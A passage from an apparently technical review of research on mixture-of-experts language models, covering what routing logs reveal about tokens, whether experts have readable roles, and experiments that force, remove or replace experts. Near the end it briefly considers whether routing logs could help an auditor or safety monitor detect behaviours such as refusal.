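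The simpler decoder got 63.1% without using neighbouring tokens, so the transformer decoder's use of them cannot be the main explanation, but it may account for much of the other 28 points. A transformer can learn which words tend to follow each other and use that to fill in a missing one. Attention also puts information about earlier tokens into later tokens' vectors, and the later tokens' expert choices may reveal some of it. Nuriyev and Kulp did not separate these effects. Hiding a token's own entry and decoding the token from its neighbours' entries alone would be one way to do so.

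Differences in measurement probably explain some of the contrast too. Ye and colleagues' probes for token identity covered only the top 100 tokens. These are presumably common words and punctuation marks, whose routing may depend more than usual on context. Nuriyev and Kulp's decoder covered the whole vocabulary and was trained on 100 million tokens.

### Recoverable information and used information

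Recovering information from the log doesn't show that the network uses it there. Later layers never receive the log, and they can get the same information from the residual stream. For example, a later layer that depends on the language of the text can get the language from the blind part, where Ye and colleagues found it at every layer. The traces of language in the expert choices may then be a by-product that the rest of the network doesn't use.

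A decoder can also recover information that is already in the text. Chen and colleagues compared routing over 16 tokens, starting at the marker that opens the final answer, and found that solutions with similar routing tended to give the same answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.86 on a set of science questions and 0.54 on a maths competition. But the 16 tokens usually include the start of the answer, and routing depends on the tokens. Routing at the marker alone gave a weaker signal but is better evidence that routing reflects the answer before the model writes it.

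Li and colleagues tried to use the predictive information they had found. They trained a small controller to choose among five routing options at layer 12 of OLMoE, based on earlier expert choices. The model's average prediction error was 2.6908 with the controller and 2.6923 with ordinary routing, a difference within the noise. Always choosing the best of the five options would have given 2.6473, so there was room for improvement. The controller's failure is only weak evidence that the information is useless, because training never improved any of the learned controllers on the validation data.

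A failed probe of a router's choices is also weak evidence that information is absent, because a stronger probe may still find it. Nuriyev and Kulp recovered 63% of the tokens with one decoder and 91% with another from the same kind of log. They report that earlier work with logistic regression, a linear method, had only limited success.

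## Descriptive studies: whether experts have readable roles

A routing log contains only expert numbers, so it misleads people only if someone gives an expert a wrong or incomplete label, such as "dates" for expert 7. Researchers who have tried to label experts disagree about how many roles each one has, and some doubt that individual experts are the right thing to label.

### One small task per expert

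Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) give the most optimistic account in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They argue that a typical expert performs one narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and that few experts cover a whole field such as biology.

Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in 14 layers of three models. To label an expert, they found the text on which it had the largest effect. They measured the effect on each token by multiplying the gate weight by the length of the expert's output, because a router can select an expert whose output is close to zero. A language model read the 20 passages with the highest values, along with the three words that the expert's output favoured most there, and wrote a one-sentence label. A scoring model then saw 10 passages where the expert was active and 10 where other experts were, and judged which fit the label. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8.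 One OLMoE expert responds to patents and legal citations, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

They also tested 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences written to fit the labels. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", one expert should run at the second "the" and push the model towards "room". In most cases the tested expert was among the eight that contributed most to the target word. OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so every expert that runs is in the top eight. The result therefore shows that the labels predict selection on new text, but not how much the selected expert contributes. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, close to the 87.5% expected from random choices.

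Part of their case rests on single neurons inside the experts. For each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and kinds of code, they looked for the neuron that best detected it. The best neuron in an MoE model usually did better than the best in an ordinary model. This comparison favors the MoE, since the search covers every expert and tests each one only on tokens the router had already sent to it. Even if each neuron detects a single concept, the expert as a whole may not have a single role, because the 1,024 neurons in an OLMoE expert could detect 1,024 unrelated things.

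### Many unrelated features per expert

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, think that each expert must handle several fine-grained topics and constructions, because language has far more of them than a layer has experts. They argue that it is useful for a router to combine unrelated ones, since topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other.

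They found these topics with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a token's vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, called a *feature*, tends to respond to one recognisable thing. The dictionaries for gpt-oss-20b contain 131,072 features, of which about 64 or 128 are active for a given token.

For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and sorted descriptions of them into about 50 groups by meaning. They reasoned that if an expert had one coherent domain, its features would all fall into one group. On average, they fell into 11.3 groups in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE, compared with 16.6 for random features. Exactly one group is too strict a standard, because even a perfectly organized router couldn't divide 50 groups evenly among 32 experts, but the measured averages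 are still far above one or two.

The explanation for one expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b covers bruises and other medical conditions, programming and scientific notation, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. A shorter label, "medical", would fit only some of the expert's tokens.

### How well explanations predict routing

The method that produced this explanation is also called RouterInterp. For each expert, it selects 45 features by estimating how much each one raises the expert's score relative to the score needed for the expert to be selected. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 then reads passages in which a feature is active, some where the token went to the expert and some where it did not, and writes one description for the whole expert.

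GPT-5.6 Luna used the descriptions to predict routing on unseen text. For each expert, it judged 15 passages with the tokens sent to that expert highlighted, and 85 passages in which the expert never ran, with random tokens highlighted. The table gives the average F1.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
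| Labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

In gpt-oss-20b, the version with 64 active features found 64% of the expert's passages, and 47% of the passages it flagged were the expert's. At those rates, someone judging the 100 passages would find about 10 of the 15, miss 5 and wrongly flag 11 others. This is much better than guessing but too unreliable to decide what a single routing choice means. The real task is probably harder, because passages in which an expert never runs are likely to be unusually far from its normal subjects.

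Much of the gap between the third row and the scores above 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported comes from the mix of examples. A scorer that accepts 80% of the right passages and 20% of the wrong ones has an F1 of 0.80 when the two are equally common, but only 0.55 when 15% of the passages are right. Herbst and colleagues also took their test passages from the text where experts were most active, and their scorer accepted looser matches. Lasy and colleagues found that 19% of the OLMoE labels made this way were so narrow that they scored zero on ordinary text.

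Some of what RouterInterp fails to explain is missing from the features themselves, before they are put into words. Classifiers given all the active features predicted expert selection with an average F1 of 0.73 at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, but only 0.44 at layer 16, where the autoencoder reconstructs the vectors worst. The token's vector fully determines the router's choice, so the errors come from gaps in the features' description of that vector, not from randomness in the router. One gap is built into the method because the features describe the vector before the layer's attention step, while the router receives it afterwards.

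The written explanations lose more. They draw on 45 features for each of 32 experts, or 1,440 in total, about 1% of the dictionary. Going from 25 features to 45 made a description about 90 tokens longer but raised the score by only 0.03.

### Readable paths through unreadable experts

A sequence of experts may mean a lot even if a single expert means little. Ye and colleagues recorded the top-scoring expert at each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text, then grouped tokens that had the same sequence of nine experts. One group contained words for exhibitions in English and Chinese. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. Ye and colleagues describe these groups as typical of thousands of coherent ones.

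They also plotted 500 paths of the colon through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paths differed visibly between colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce something and colons in clock times. A label that names only the token would miss this difference. But the three kinds of colon also appear in different kinds of text, such as code and server logs, so the paths may reflect the kind of text more than the colon's function.

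The groups are coherent partly because they are narrow. Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, so two tokens out of 10 million will rarely share one unless their vectors are very similar. Ye and colleagues' clustering of the visible and blind parts, described in the previous section, shows that readable groups are easy to get. An automatic scorer rated at least 95% of the clusters as interpretable, whether they came from the visible parts, the blind parts or the whole vectors. The visible parts' clusters differed from the others only in the variety of their tokens.

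Ye and colleagues do not report what share of tokens follows a shared path, or test whether a path's label predicts which new tokens will follow it. Without a test like RouterInterp's on unseen text, the evidence supports readable meanings for some paths but not for routing as a whole.

A path is also not a set of independent judgements. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, traced router scores back to earlier parts of four models. Leaving normalisation aside, a token's vector h is its starting vector h₀ plus the outputs o_c of all earlier components, so the scores split into a sum:

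$$Wh = Wh_0 + \sum_c W o_c$$

Each term is one component's contribution to the scores. MoE layers usually contributed more than attention layers, and some components influenced routing in many later layers. A single early component could therefore shape much of a nine-expert path. The result also gives some support to Ye and colleagues' view, which their probes could not establish, that experts prepare the input for the next router.

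### Routing as a by-product of geometry

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on experts having roles. They turn the rule mentioned earlier, that similar vectors must get similar scores, into a bound. For two tokens i and j, they prove that

$$\|Wh_i - Wh_j\| \le \|W\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(h_i - h_j)\| + \|W(I-\Pi)(h_i - h_j)\|$$

Π keeps only the directions along which the tokens in a dataset vary most. The double bars denote the length of a vector or, for a matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The first term on the right is the distance between the tokens in those main directions, times the largest factor by which the router can stretch it. The second term covers the other directions and is small if the tokens hardly differ there.

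The two-expert router used earlier, with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 1.41, so if a token moves by 0.1, its scores move by at most 0.14. But tokens with the same scores aren't necessarily close together. The tokens (2, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 2) are 1.41 apart, which allows their scores to differ by up to 2, yet both score 5 and 1.

The paper's abstract nevertheless calls similarity between vectors "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. Its measurements contradict the claim of necessity, since distant vectors sometimes had similar scores. The claim of sufficiency needs a qualification, because when two experts' scores are nearly tied, a tiny change can replace one with the other.

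The bound holds for any matrix, trained or random, so it can't show that routing is meaningless. If the vectors for dates lie close together, one expert may well receive most dates, and the label "dates" will predict when that expert is selected, whatever the cause. Routing depends on the router's weights as well as the geometry of the vectors, so two routers can divide the same vectors differently.

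Three further experiments test human expectations more directly. In the first, Wang and colleagues took 60 language models' solutions to 30 competition maths problems and compared which experts the solutions activated in three MoEs. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of use. The lists for different models' solutions to the same problem overlapped by about 60%, calculated as for the sorting programs in the previous section. The overlap was roughly the same for one model's solutions to different problems, and higher for one model's repeated solutions to the same problem.

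The 60% is hard to interpret alone. If a layer used its experts almost evenly, each list would contain about 80% of them, and two random lists of that size would overlap by about 67%. Other studies report that some experts run for nearly every text, and such experts may also account for some of the overlap. The comparison between the groups is more informative, because it shows that the problem being solved affected expert use no more than the identity of the model that wrote the solution did.

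The second experiment compared expert use in a model called Ling-mini across pairs of related prompts, for example requests to explain one concept in plain and in mathematical language. Expert use was nearly identical while the model read both prompts. Once it started writing, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the routing on the prompts didn't reveal which pairs would diverge. Anyone who labels a request from its prompt routing alone could miss how the model will handle it.

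The third concerns the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, where, as the previous section mentioned, an exam question and a passage about Wimbledon used almost the same experts. Wang and colleagues tested how much the other experts mattered by keeping only 12 of the 32 in the last two layers, which they chose using a single handwritten paragraph. Prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts from four subjects, but much more on text that included generated answers. They suspect that the token vectors converge because gpt-oss starts every answer with the same few tokens. Consistent with this, a model without that kind of structured reasoning did not show a comparable collapse, and removing the chat format from gpt-oss's prompts weakened the collapse. Token vectors in some models also grow more alike with depth, and load balancing pushes the router to counteract this. The collapse therefore shows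 that an expert's label can fail at one stage of a model's processing, but not that deep layers in general ignore the input.

### Real conflicts and different units

Herbst and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues disagree about the same unit, and partly about the same model. Both could be right if an expert has a strong effect on one kind of token and a weak effect on many others, since one group selected text by the size of the expert's contribution and the other by whether the expert ran. Scoring RouterInterp's explanations separately for strong and weak contributions would help settle this. For someone with only a log of expert choices, the less favorable result is the relevant one, because the log includes both weak and strong contributions without distinguishing them.

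Lasy and colleagues and Ye and colleagues don't conflict in this way, since both find that single experts respond to unrelated things. One group describes experts through features, and the other looks for meaning in paths. A path could be specific even if every expert on it has dozens of roles, just as a few ambiguous clues can together identify one person.

Wang and colleagues' results on whole texts are also compatible with experts that do small tasks. Two people can solve the same problem with very different amounts of LaTeX, so an expert that closes LaTeX brackets would run at different rates for the two solutions. The results do contradict the expectation that routing follows the topic. Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly that explaining routing is at least as hard as explaining the vectors. This fits RouterInterp's results fairly well, since RouterInterp's explanations depend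 on a dictionary for describing those vectors.

### When an expert runs and what it adds

RouterInterp's scores all measure how well a description predicts selection, whereas Herbst and colleagues measured inputs and outputs separately in OLMoE. They grouped the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters, then compared each expert with its layer's average, first by the tokens it received and then by the words its output favoured. In late layers, the outputs became much more specialised, especially with the finest clusters. Finer clusters tend to raise scores automatically, so only the size of that increase is informative, but the contrast between inputs and outputs doesn't depend on it. They conclude that many late experts receive fairly general text and favour a narrow set of words. A label based only on an expert's inputs would miss this specialisation in its outputs.

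Even the words an expert favours show only its direct effect on the next word. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is noisy in early layers, because later layers still have to process the output. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether routers group tokens that look alike or tokens that need the same processing. An expert that runs for every date and nothing else could fairly be labelled "dates", but it might work out the day of the week, choose the punctuation after the year or add almost nothing. If the residual stream already contained the weekday, the model could give the same answer without that expert.

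## Interventions on which experts run

Decoders and labels show what an observer can learn from expert choices. To find out whether the model itself uses those choices, researchers have to change them and check whether the output changes.

### Necessity, sufficiency and the routing share

An expert choice is *necessary* for a behaviour if blocking the choice stops the behaviour, and *sufficient* if forcing the choice produces the behaviour on an input that would not otherwise lead to it. A choice can meet one condition without the other. If two experts can both handle dates, forcing either one might be enough, but the model could still handle dates with one of them blocked. An expert that is necessary for handling dates might still do nothing for a token whose vector contains no date.

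Researchers can also measure how much of the difference between two inputs passes through routing. They run the model on input A but force it to use the expert choices it made on input B. Let P(x, r) be the probability of some answer when the model runs on input x with the choices from input r. The *routing share* is then

$$\frac{P(A,A)-P(A,B)}{P(A,A)-P(B,B)}$$

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 on input A and 0.2 on input B, so switching inputs lowers it by 0.7. Keeping input A and forcing only the routing from B lowers it to 0.8, a drop of 0.1. Routing therefore carries 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, of the change. The rest comes mainly from the different vectors that the experts and attention layers process.

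The reverse test, running B with the choices from A, can give a different share. If it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the share in that direction is three sevenths. When the two shares differ, the effect of the choices depends on the vectors the experts receive, so neither number is *the* share. The share also depends on the scale, and the one seventh becomes 23% if the effect is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

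The test requires inputs whose tokens line up, because otherwise there is no sensible way to copy the expert choices from one input to another. The experimenters also have to decide whether to copy the gate weights along with the choices.

Forcing an unusual expert to run can change the model's output simply by disturbing the model. A convincing experiment therefore also forces random experts in the same way, for comparison. Some of these should match the target expert in how often they normally run and in the size of their outputs, because a larger expert output has a larger effect on the model, whatever it contains. The forced expert's gate weight should also stay within its normal range, because an effect that appears at a weight of 0.96 may not exist at 0.2.

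### Forcing an expert path

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested sufficiency by forcing tokens onto whole expert paths, mainly in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They built each path from a few example tokens, such as "prayer", "scripture" and "faith" for religion. At every layer, they recorded the top-scoring expert for each example and chose the most common one as the target. To force a token onto the path, they added 8 to the target expert's score, usually in layers 16 to 31 of the model's 48. The router still selected the other seven experts. As a control, they gave the same boost to one random expert per layer.

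Athmaram and colleagues tested format with the colons that Ye and colleagues had studied. In layers 8 to 39, they forced a colon in a Python type annotation onto the path of a colon in a clock time. The model normally continued with a type, such as "float", but on the forced path the share of digits in its output rose from 0.087 to 0.792. A random path lowered the share to 0.018. Athmaram and colleagues emphasise that the forced path produced 44 times as many digits as the random one, but because the random path suppressed digits, the ninefold rise over the unmodified model is the fairer figure. Many of the outputs were strings like "188108824081", which are not times, so the path seems to have carried something closer to "write digits" than to "this is a clock time".

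For topics, the experimenters built a religion path from Chinese tokens and forced it on 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". Using two languages ruled out the path just repeating the tokens it came from. English religion words became 7.1 times as likely as with a random path, and words on a second, held-out list became 12.4 times as likely. The effect was larger than with any of 30 random paths. A money path made money words 3.6 times as likely, but the model wrote about money no more than it did with a random path.

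Athmaram and colleagues suspect that format reaches the text because it reinforces itself, with each digit making further digits likely. They tested this by forcing the clock-time path for only part of the output.

| Tokens on the forced path | Share of digits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.085 |
| First only | 0.21 |
| First four | 0.60 |
| All except the first four | 0.41 |
| All twelve | 0.79 |

This is good evidence that digits persist once they start, but it doesn't show that topics have little effect because they don't persist. A simpler explanation is that the increase in religion words was too small to be noticeable in a short text, whether or not those words reinforce themselves. Even after the increase, their total probability was only 0.0083 per token, or about one word in 120 tokens. The clock-time path raised the probability of its own tokens above 0.4.

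Of nine concepts, religion and money responded strongly, law responded weakly, and medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not respond reliably. The path built from nature tokens raised religion words and lowered nature words, so a concept's path can push the output towards a different concept. Neither the rarity of a concept's words nor the distinctiveness of their vectors explained the differences between concepts. Language also did not respond, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that language lies mostly in the router-blind part.

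The boost changed gate weights as well as which experts ran. With a boost of 6, the target expert already had the top score at every forced layer, yet raising the boost to 8 increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457. The boost gave the target a weight of about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for an expert that ranks first without a boost.

To separate the effect of an expert's identity from that of its weight, Athmaram and colleagues forced either the religion expert or a random one into the selected set at weights they chose themselves. At a weight of 0.42, the religion expert made religion words 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model, while the random expert did not make them more likely. At 0.125, the religion expert had no effect. The full religion path also did better than paths of experts matched for frequency (3.7 times) or output size (6.6 times).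 They conclude that the expert's identity determines the direction of the effect and its weight determines the size.

That is probably right for strong interventions but less certain for normal use. The model rescales the weights after they are set, so the experts ran at about 0.55 and 0.27. The natural weight of 0.42 lies between the one that worked and the one that did not. The 3.45 also has a wide 95% interval, from 1.44 to 9.82, and the corresponding increase on the second word list was not statistically significant.

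The results vary a lot between models.

| Model | Experts selected | Concepts with their own path | Religion words, forced path relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6 of 6 | 7.1 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 6 of 6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 3 of 6 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 5 of 6 | 0.2 |

Athmaram and colleagues suggest that steering works where a concept has its own path. The table gives little support for this, because steering had the second-strongest effect in the model with the fewest distinct paths and almost no effect in OLMoE, which had distinct paths.

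Gate weights can also easily confuse such a comparison, as they did in OLMoE. OLMoE does not rescale its gate weights, so the boost raised the total weight of the selected experts from about 0.4 to 0.98, and forcing the clock-time path had no effect on digits. When the experimenters held the total at its normal value, forcing the path raised the share of digits from 0.043 to 0.281, although only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

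### Forcing English experts on other languages

Multilingual models offer a more practical test of sufficiency. They often solve a maths problem in English but fail on its translation, and their middle-layer routing differs most from English for the languages they know poorly. Bandarkar and colleagues tested whether this difference in routing contributes to the failure. They found experts that run much more often on English maths or medical text than on general text, then raised those experts' scores while the model answered questions in other languages. With gpt-oss-20b on maths, they forced the experts to run for every token.

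| Model | Maths, other languages | After intervention | Maths in English | After intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% | 78.0% | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% | 58.9% | 88.0% | 85.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% | 71.5% | 89.6% | 89.2% |

On medical questions, the averages for other languages rose by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Results for individual languages were less consistent. In gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on maths in Swahili rose from 52.4% to 62.0%, while accuracy in Chinese fell by 2.8 points.

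The location of the intervention mattered more than its strength. Including layers slightly outside the middle region lowered accuracy, and so did random changes to the routing. Switching experts off never helped. These failures make the gains more credible because they show that just disturbing the routing doesn't improve the answers. But Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the number of experts and the strength of the boost for each model, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new tasks.

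Even at face value, the intervention closed only 5% to 13% of the gap in maths performance between English and the other languages. It forced a few experts to run instead of copying the whole English path, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the gap routing causes. Copying the whole path would be hard because a translation has different tokens in a different order. Still, routing appears to be a real but small cause of the gap. The models probably fail mostly because the vectors contain less of the information the experts need.

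### Blocking and replacing single experts

Tests of necessity have mostly found that a model can do without any one expert. Developers use routing statistics to decide which experts to delete when they shrink a model. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) examined whether four such statistics identify the experts that matter: how often an expert runs, its average gate weight, the average size of its output, and how much its output varies.

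At each of 200 tokens, each test compared the effect of removing only the running expert that ranked highest on a statistic with the effect of removing only the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic identified important experts, removing the highest-ranked one should have raised the prediction error more. It did not reliably do so in any of 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. Even an expert's gate weight at the same token predicted its importance only in OLMoE's last layer, and only weakly.

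Engmann and colleagues then removed several experts at once from a single OLMoE layer, starting with the highest-weighted ones. In the early and middle layers they tested, removing seven of the eight running experts raised the average error by less than 0.083 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A rise of 0.083 nats corresponds to lowering the probability of the right token by about 8%. In the last layer, removing two experts raised the average error by 0.155 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431 nats, which corresponds to lowering that probability by about 35%.

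A small loss in the early layers may mean that the experts there add little, rather than that they duplicate each other. Removing one expert moved the token's vector 41 times as far in the last layer as in the first. Later layers may also compensate for a missing expert. The averages come from ordinary text, much of which is easy to predict, so an expert that is essential for a rare behaviour could look dispensable.

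Athmaram and colleagues looked for such a specific effect by removing a religion expert that the model itself had selected, using prompts with a missing word. Religion words lost 0.26 percentage points more than after removing a control expert, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.62 to a gain of 0.04. This result is inconclusive, and they did not test removing a whole path. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports large effects from removing single experts, but in a model with an unusual router that compares vectors by direction.

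In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced experts instead of removing them, which keeps the number of running experts the same. They gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B multiple-choice questions. At the last token of the prompt, they swapped a selected expert for one of the highest-scoring rejected experts, in one, two or three layers. They then measured how much the gap between the scores of the correct answer and its strongest rival changed.

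Changing two or three experts at once moved this difference by an average of 0.11 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. This changes the odds between the two answers by about 11% and 49%, which would matter only when the answers were already close. Adding up the measured effects of single replacements identified only 69% of the five most influential combinations in Qwen and 77% in Gemma. The effects therefore don't simply add up, and studies that change one expert at a time miss part of what combinations do.

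A replacement in one layer changes the vectors that later routers receive, so in most combinations at least one later layer selected different experts. Xu and colleagues repeated the runs with the original experts fixed in all later layers, but let the gate weights change. The average size of the effect was 91% of its normal value in Qwen and 93% in Gemma.

Later routing may have carried more than 7% to 9% of the effect, because an average size can hide changes in individual cases. A method that predicts effects from derivatives was almost exact when the later choices were fixed. With free routing, its average error was 0.055 in Qwen, about half the average effect. Later changes of experts apparently raised or lowered many individual results substantially without making the effects much larger on average. The drop in prediction error doesn't measure routing's share of the effect because,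 as Xu and colleagues caution, fixing the later choices also changes the effect being predicted.

### Routes the model did not take

A model's usual route may not be its best one. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, explain this by the way routers learn. Let y be the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs and L the prediction loss. For a router that takes the softmax over the selected experts only, the derivative of the loss with respect to expert j's score is

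$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\,\nabla_y L\cdot\big(E_j(h)-y\big) & \text{if } j \in S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a selected expert's output moves the sum in a direction that lowers the loss, training raises that expert's score. A rejected expert doesn't run, so the update can't reflect whether it would have done better. In models that take the softmax over all experts, such as OLMoE, a rejected expert's score does receive a gradient because it affects the other experts' weights, but that gradient doesn't depend on what the rejected expert would have computed. Load balancing can make neglected experts run more often, but it doesn't compare experts on a particular token either.

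Yoon and colleagues tested how much better the alternatives were. They collected correct solutions to hard maths problems from Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each token, they replaced the eight experts the router had chosen in the last layer with 32 other sets of eight in turn. They drew these sets at random from the 32 highest-scoring experts, favouring those with higher scores. They compared the probability that each set gave to the next token of the correct solution, and sorted the tokens by the average probability under the alternatives.

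| Average under the alternatives | Share of tokens | Usual route was best | Usual route's probability | Best route's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Up to 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

For nearly four fifths of tokens, the choice among plausible experts made almost no difference. For the hardest tokens, a better route using the same compute existed more than 99% of the time and gave the right token 20 percentage points more probability on average. In the other three models, the gap for the hardest tokens was 12 to 25 points. It was smaller in Qwen3's earlier layers, at 11 to 13 points.

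These gaps overstate how badly the router performs, because the experimenters picked the best of 33 routes after seeing the right token. Even if all the routes were equally good on average, the best one for each token would look much better than the usual one. The usual route's probability was close to the average of the alternatives. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the choice of route matters for hard tokens, but much weaker evidence that a router could learn to choose better.

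Yoon and colleagues tried to train such a router by adjusting only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to favor the better routes they had found. Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b then solved slightly more competition problems when given several attempts. But on the original solutions, the average probability of the hardest tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0% with the new router, though the set of hardest tokens changes a little with the router. Routing may cause a small part of the failure on hard problems, but the token's vector doesn't seem to contain much information that a linear router can use to find the better route.

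### When routing changes without harm

Rounding errors allow a clean measurement of the routing share because the exact and rounded runs process the same tokens. Developers often store the intermediate results of attention layers at low precision to save memory. This slightly changes the tokens' vectors and sends some tokens to different experts. In *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, Gu (2026) simulated such rounding in OLMoE and ran both the exact and the rounded computation with the routing from each run. Gu copied the gate weights along with the expert choices, so the result measures their combined effect. The table shows the increase in prediction error, in nats per token.

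| | Routing from the exact run | Routing from the rounded run |
|---|---|---|
| Exact computation | 0 | 0.0092 |
| Rounded computation | 0.0582 | 0.0757 |

With rounded computation, the routing adds 0.0175 nats, or 23% of the total damage. With exact computation, it adds 0.0092 nats, or 12%. This is a real-model example of the difference between directions described earlier. Five repeats of the measurement with rounded computation gave an average share of 31%, and the share in Qwen1.5-MoE was 29%.

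A net share can hide larger effects that cancel out. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, changed routing harmed some tokens, which raised the error by 0.204 nats, and helped others, which lowered it by 0.182 nats. Gu could use the closeness of the router's decision to predict whether a token's experts would change (an AUC of 0.77), but not whether the change would do harm (an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing). An auditor who notices a changed route would have the same difficulty telling whether it did harm.

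Merging models also changes which experts run. Developers merge models by combining the weights of several specialised versions, such as by averaging them, and some treat the resulting change in routing as damage to repair. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this view on three model families, each merged in two ways. Between 27% and 54% of the expert choices differed from those of the specialised model. Most of these differences came from changes in the vectors the router received, not in the router's weights.

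They then made the merged models use the specialised model's original expert choices and gate weights on science questions. Accuracy changed by between −1.6 and +1.2 percentage points, and every 95% interval included zero. Some intervals also included gains of nearly four points, so the original routing might still help a little. The amount a token's routing had changed did not predict whether restoring the original routing would help that token.

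When a test finds no effect, researchers need to check that it could have detected one. To check this, Wang and colleagues scrambled the router scores in four layers of merged OLMoE models and then restored the correct routes, which raised accuracy by 12.5 to 14.8 points. Restoring the routes after scrambling all 16 layers raised accuracy by 27 to 33 points. Scrambling a single layer had no reliable effect.

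The merged models probably tolerate the changed routes because the new experts together produce much the same result. When Wang and colleagues sent the same vector through the old and new sets, the weighted sums had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.98. Among the individual experts that were swapped, however, even the closest pair had an average similarity below 0.1. Some of the agreement comes from experts that appear in both sets, but random sets with the same overlap and weights scored 0.11 to 0.15 lower. So a log can record a different choice of experts even when later layers receive almost the same vector.

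The same question arises when the context changes and the model's weights do not. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, ran models on questions with and without a worked example in the prompt. With h and g for the vector and gate weights without the example, and h* and g* with it, the change in the experts' combined output splits exactly into two terms:

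$$\sum_j (g^*_j-g_j)\,E_j(h)\;+\;\sum_j g^*_j\,\big(E_j(h^*)-E_j(h)\big)$$

The sum on the left is the effect of changing the routing while keeping the old vector. It includes changes in which experts run as well as changes in their weights, since an expert that does not run has a weight of zero. The sum on the right is the effect of switching to the new vector under the new routing.

Caruzzo and colleagues added the routing term at every MoE layer of three models while the models processed medical questions without the example. This changed the most likely next token 3% to 4% of the time, which is 40% to 45% as often as the example itself did. Random vectors of the same length changed it 58% to 74% as often as the routing term did, so most of the term's effect came from simply disturbing the model. The term for the new vector was far more specific, with 5.6 to 80 times the effect of random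 vectors of its own length, compared with 1.5 to 2.1 times for the routing term.

Another test used a model whose four experts all came from the same ordinary model. Changing the routing altered the layer's output by just over 1%, compared with about 9% to 14% in seven normally trained models. This confirms the earlier algebra, in which the effect of choosing a different expert shrinks as the experts' outputs become more similar.

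### Which behaviours depend on the choice

Expert choice can determine behaviour when the next token is uncertain, and the effect lasts when that token shapes later tokens. Digits meet both conditions, but most topics and most tokens of a maths solution do not, and for those the content of the vectors matters more. Refusals might resemble digits, since the first few words usually settle whether the model will help. If so, a small change in routing at the start of a response could have a large effect, even though routing explains little of the model's behaviour on average.

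None of these experiments measured the routing share for refusal, deception or any other behaviour that a safety monitor would look for. A test for refusal could use pairs of equal-length prompts that differ in one word, where the model refuses only one. Running each prompt with the other's routing would show how much of the refusal passes through the gates. Repeating the swap with random and matched experts would show whether the effect was specific to the other prompt's routing.

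Athmaram and colleagues forced one expert per layer and Xu and colleagues replaced at most three in total, so neither experiment tested a complete natural path. Nobody blocked a whole path to see whether the behaviour survived. Most of the interventions changed the gate weights as well as the choice of experts. Separating the two effects properly requires changing the weights while the same experts run.

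An auditor who relies on routing logs can err in both directions. Routes can change without affecting the answer, as in the merged models. In Gu's experiment, more than two thirds of the damage from rounding remained when the model kept the same experts and gate weights, so a routing log would have shown no change.

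## Interventions on gate weights alone

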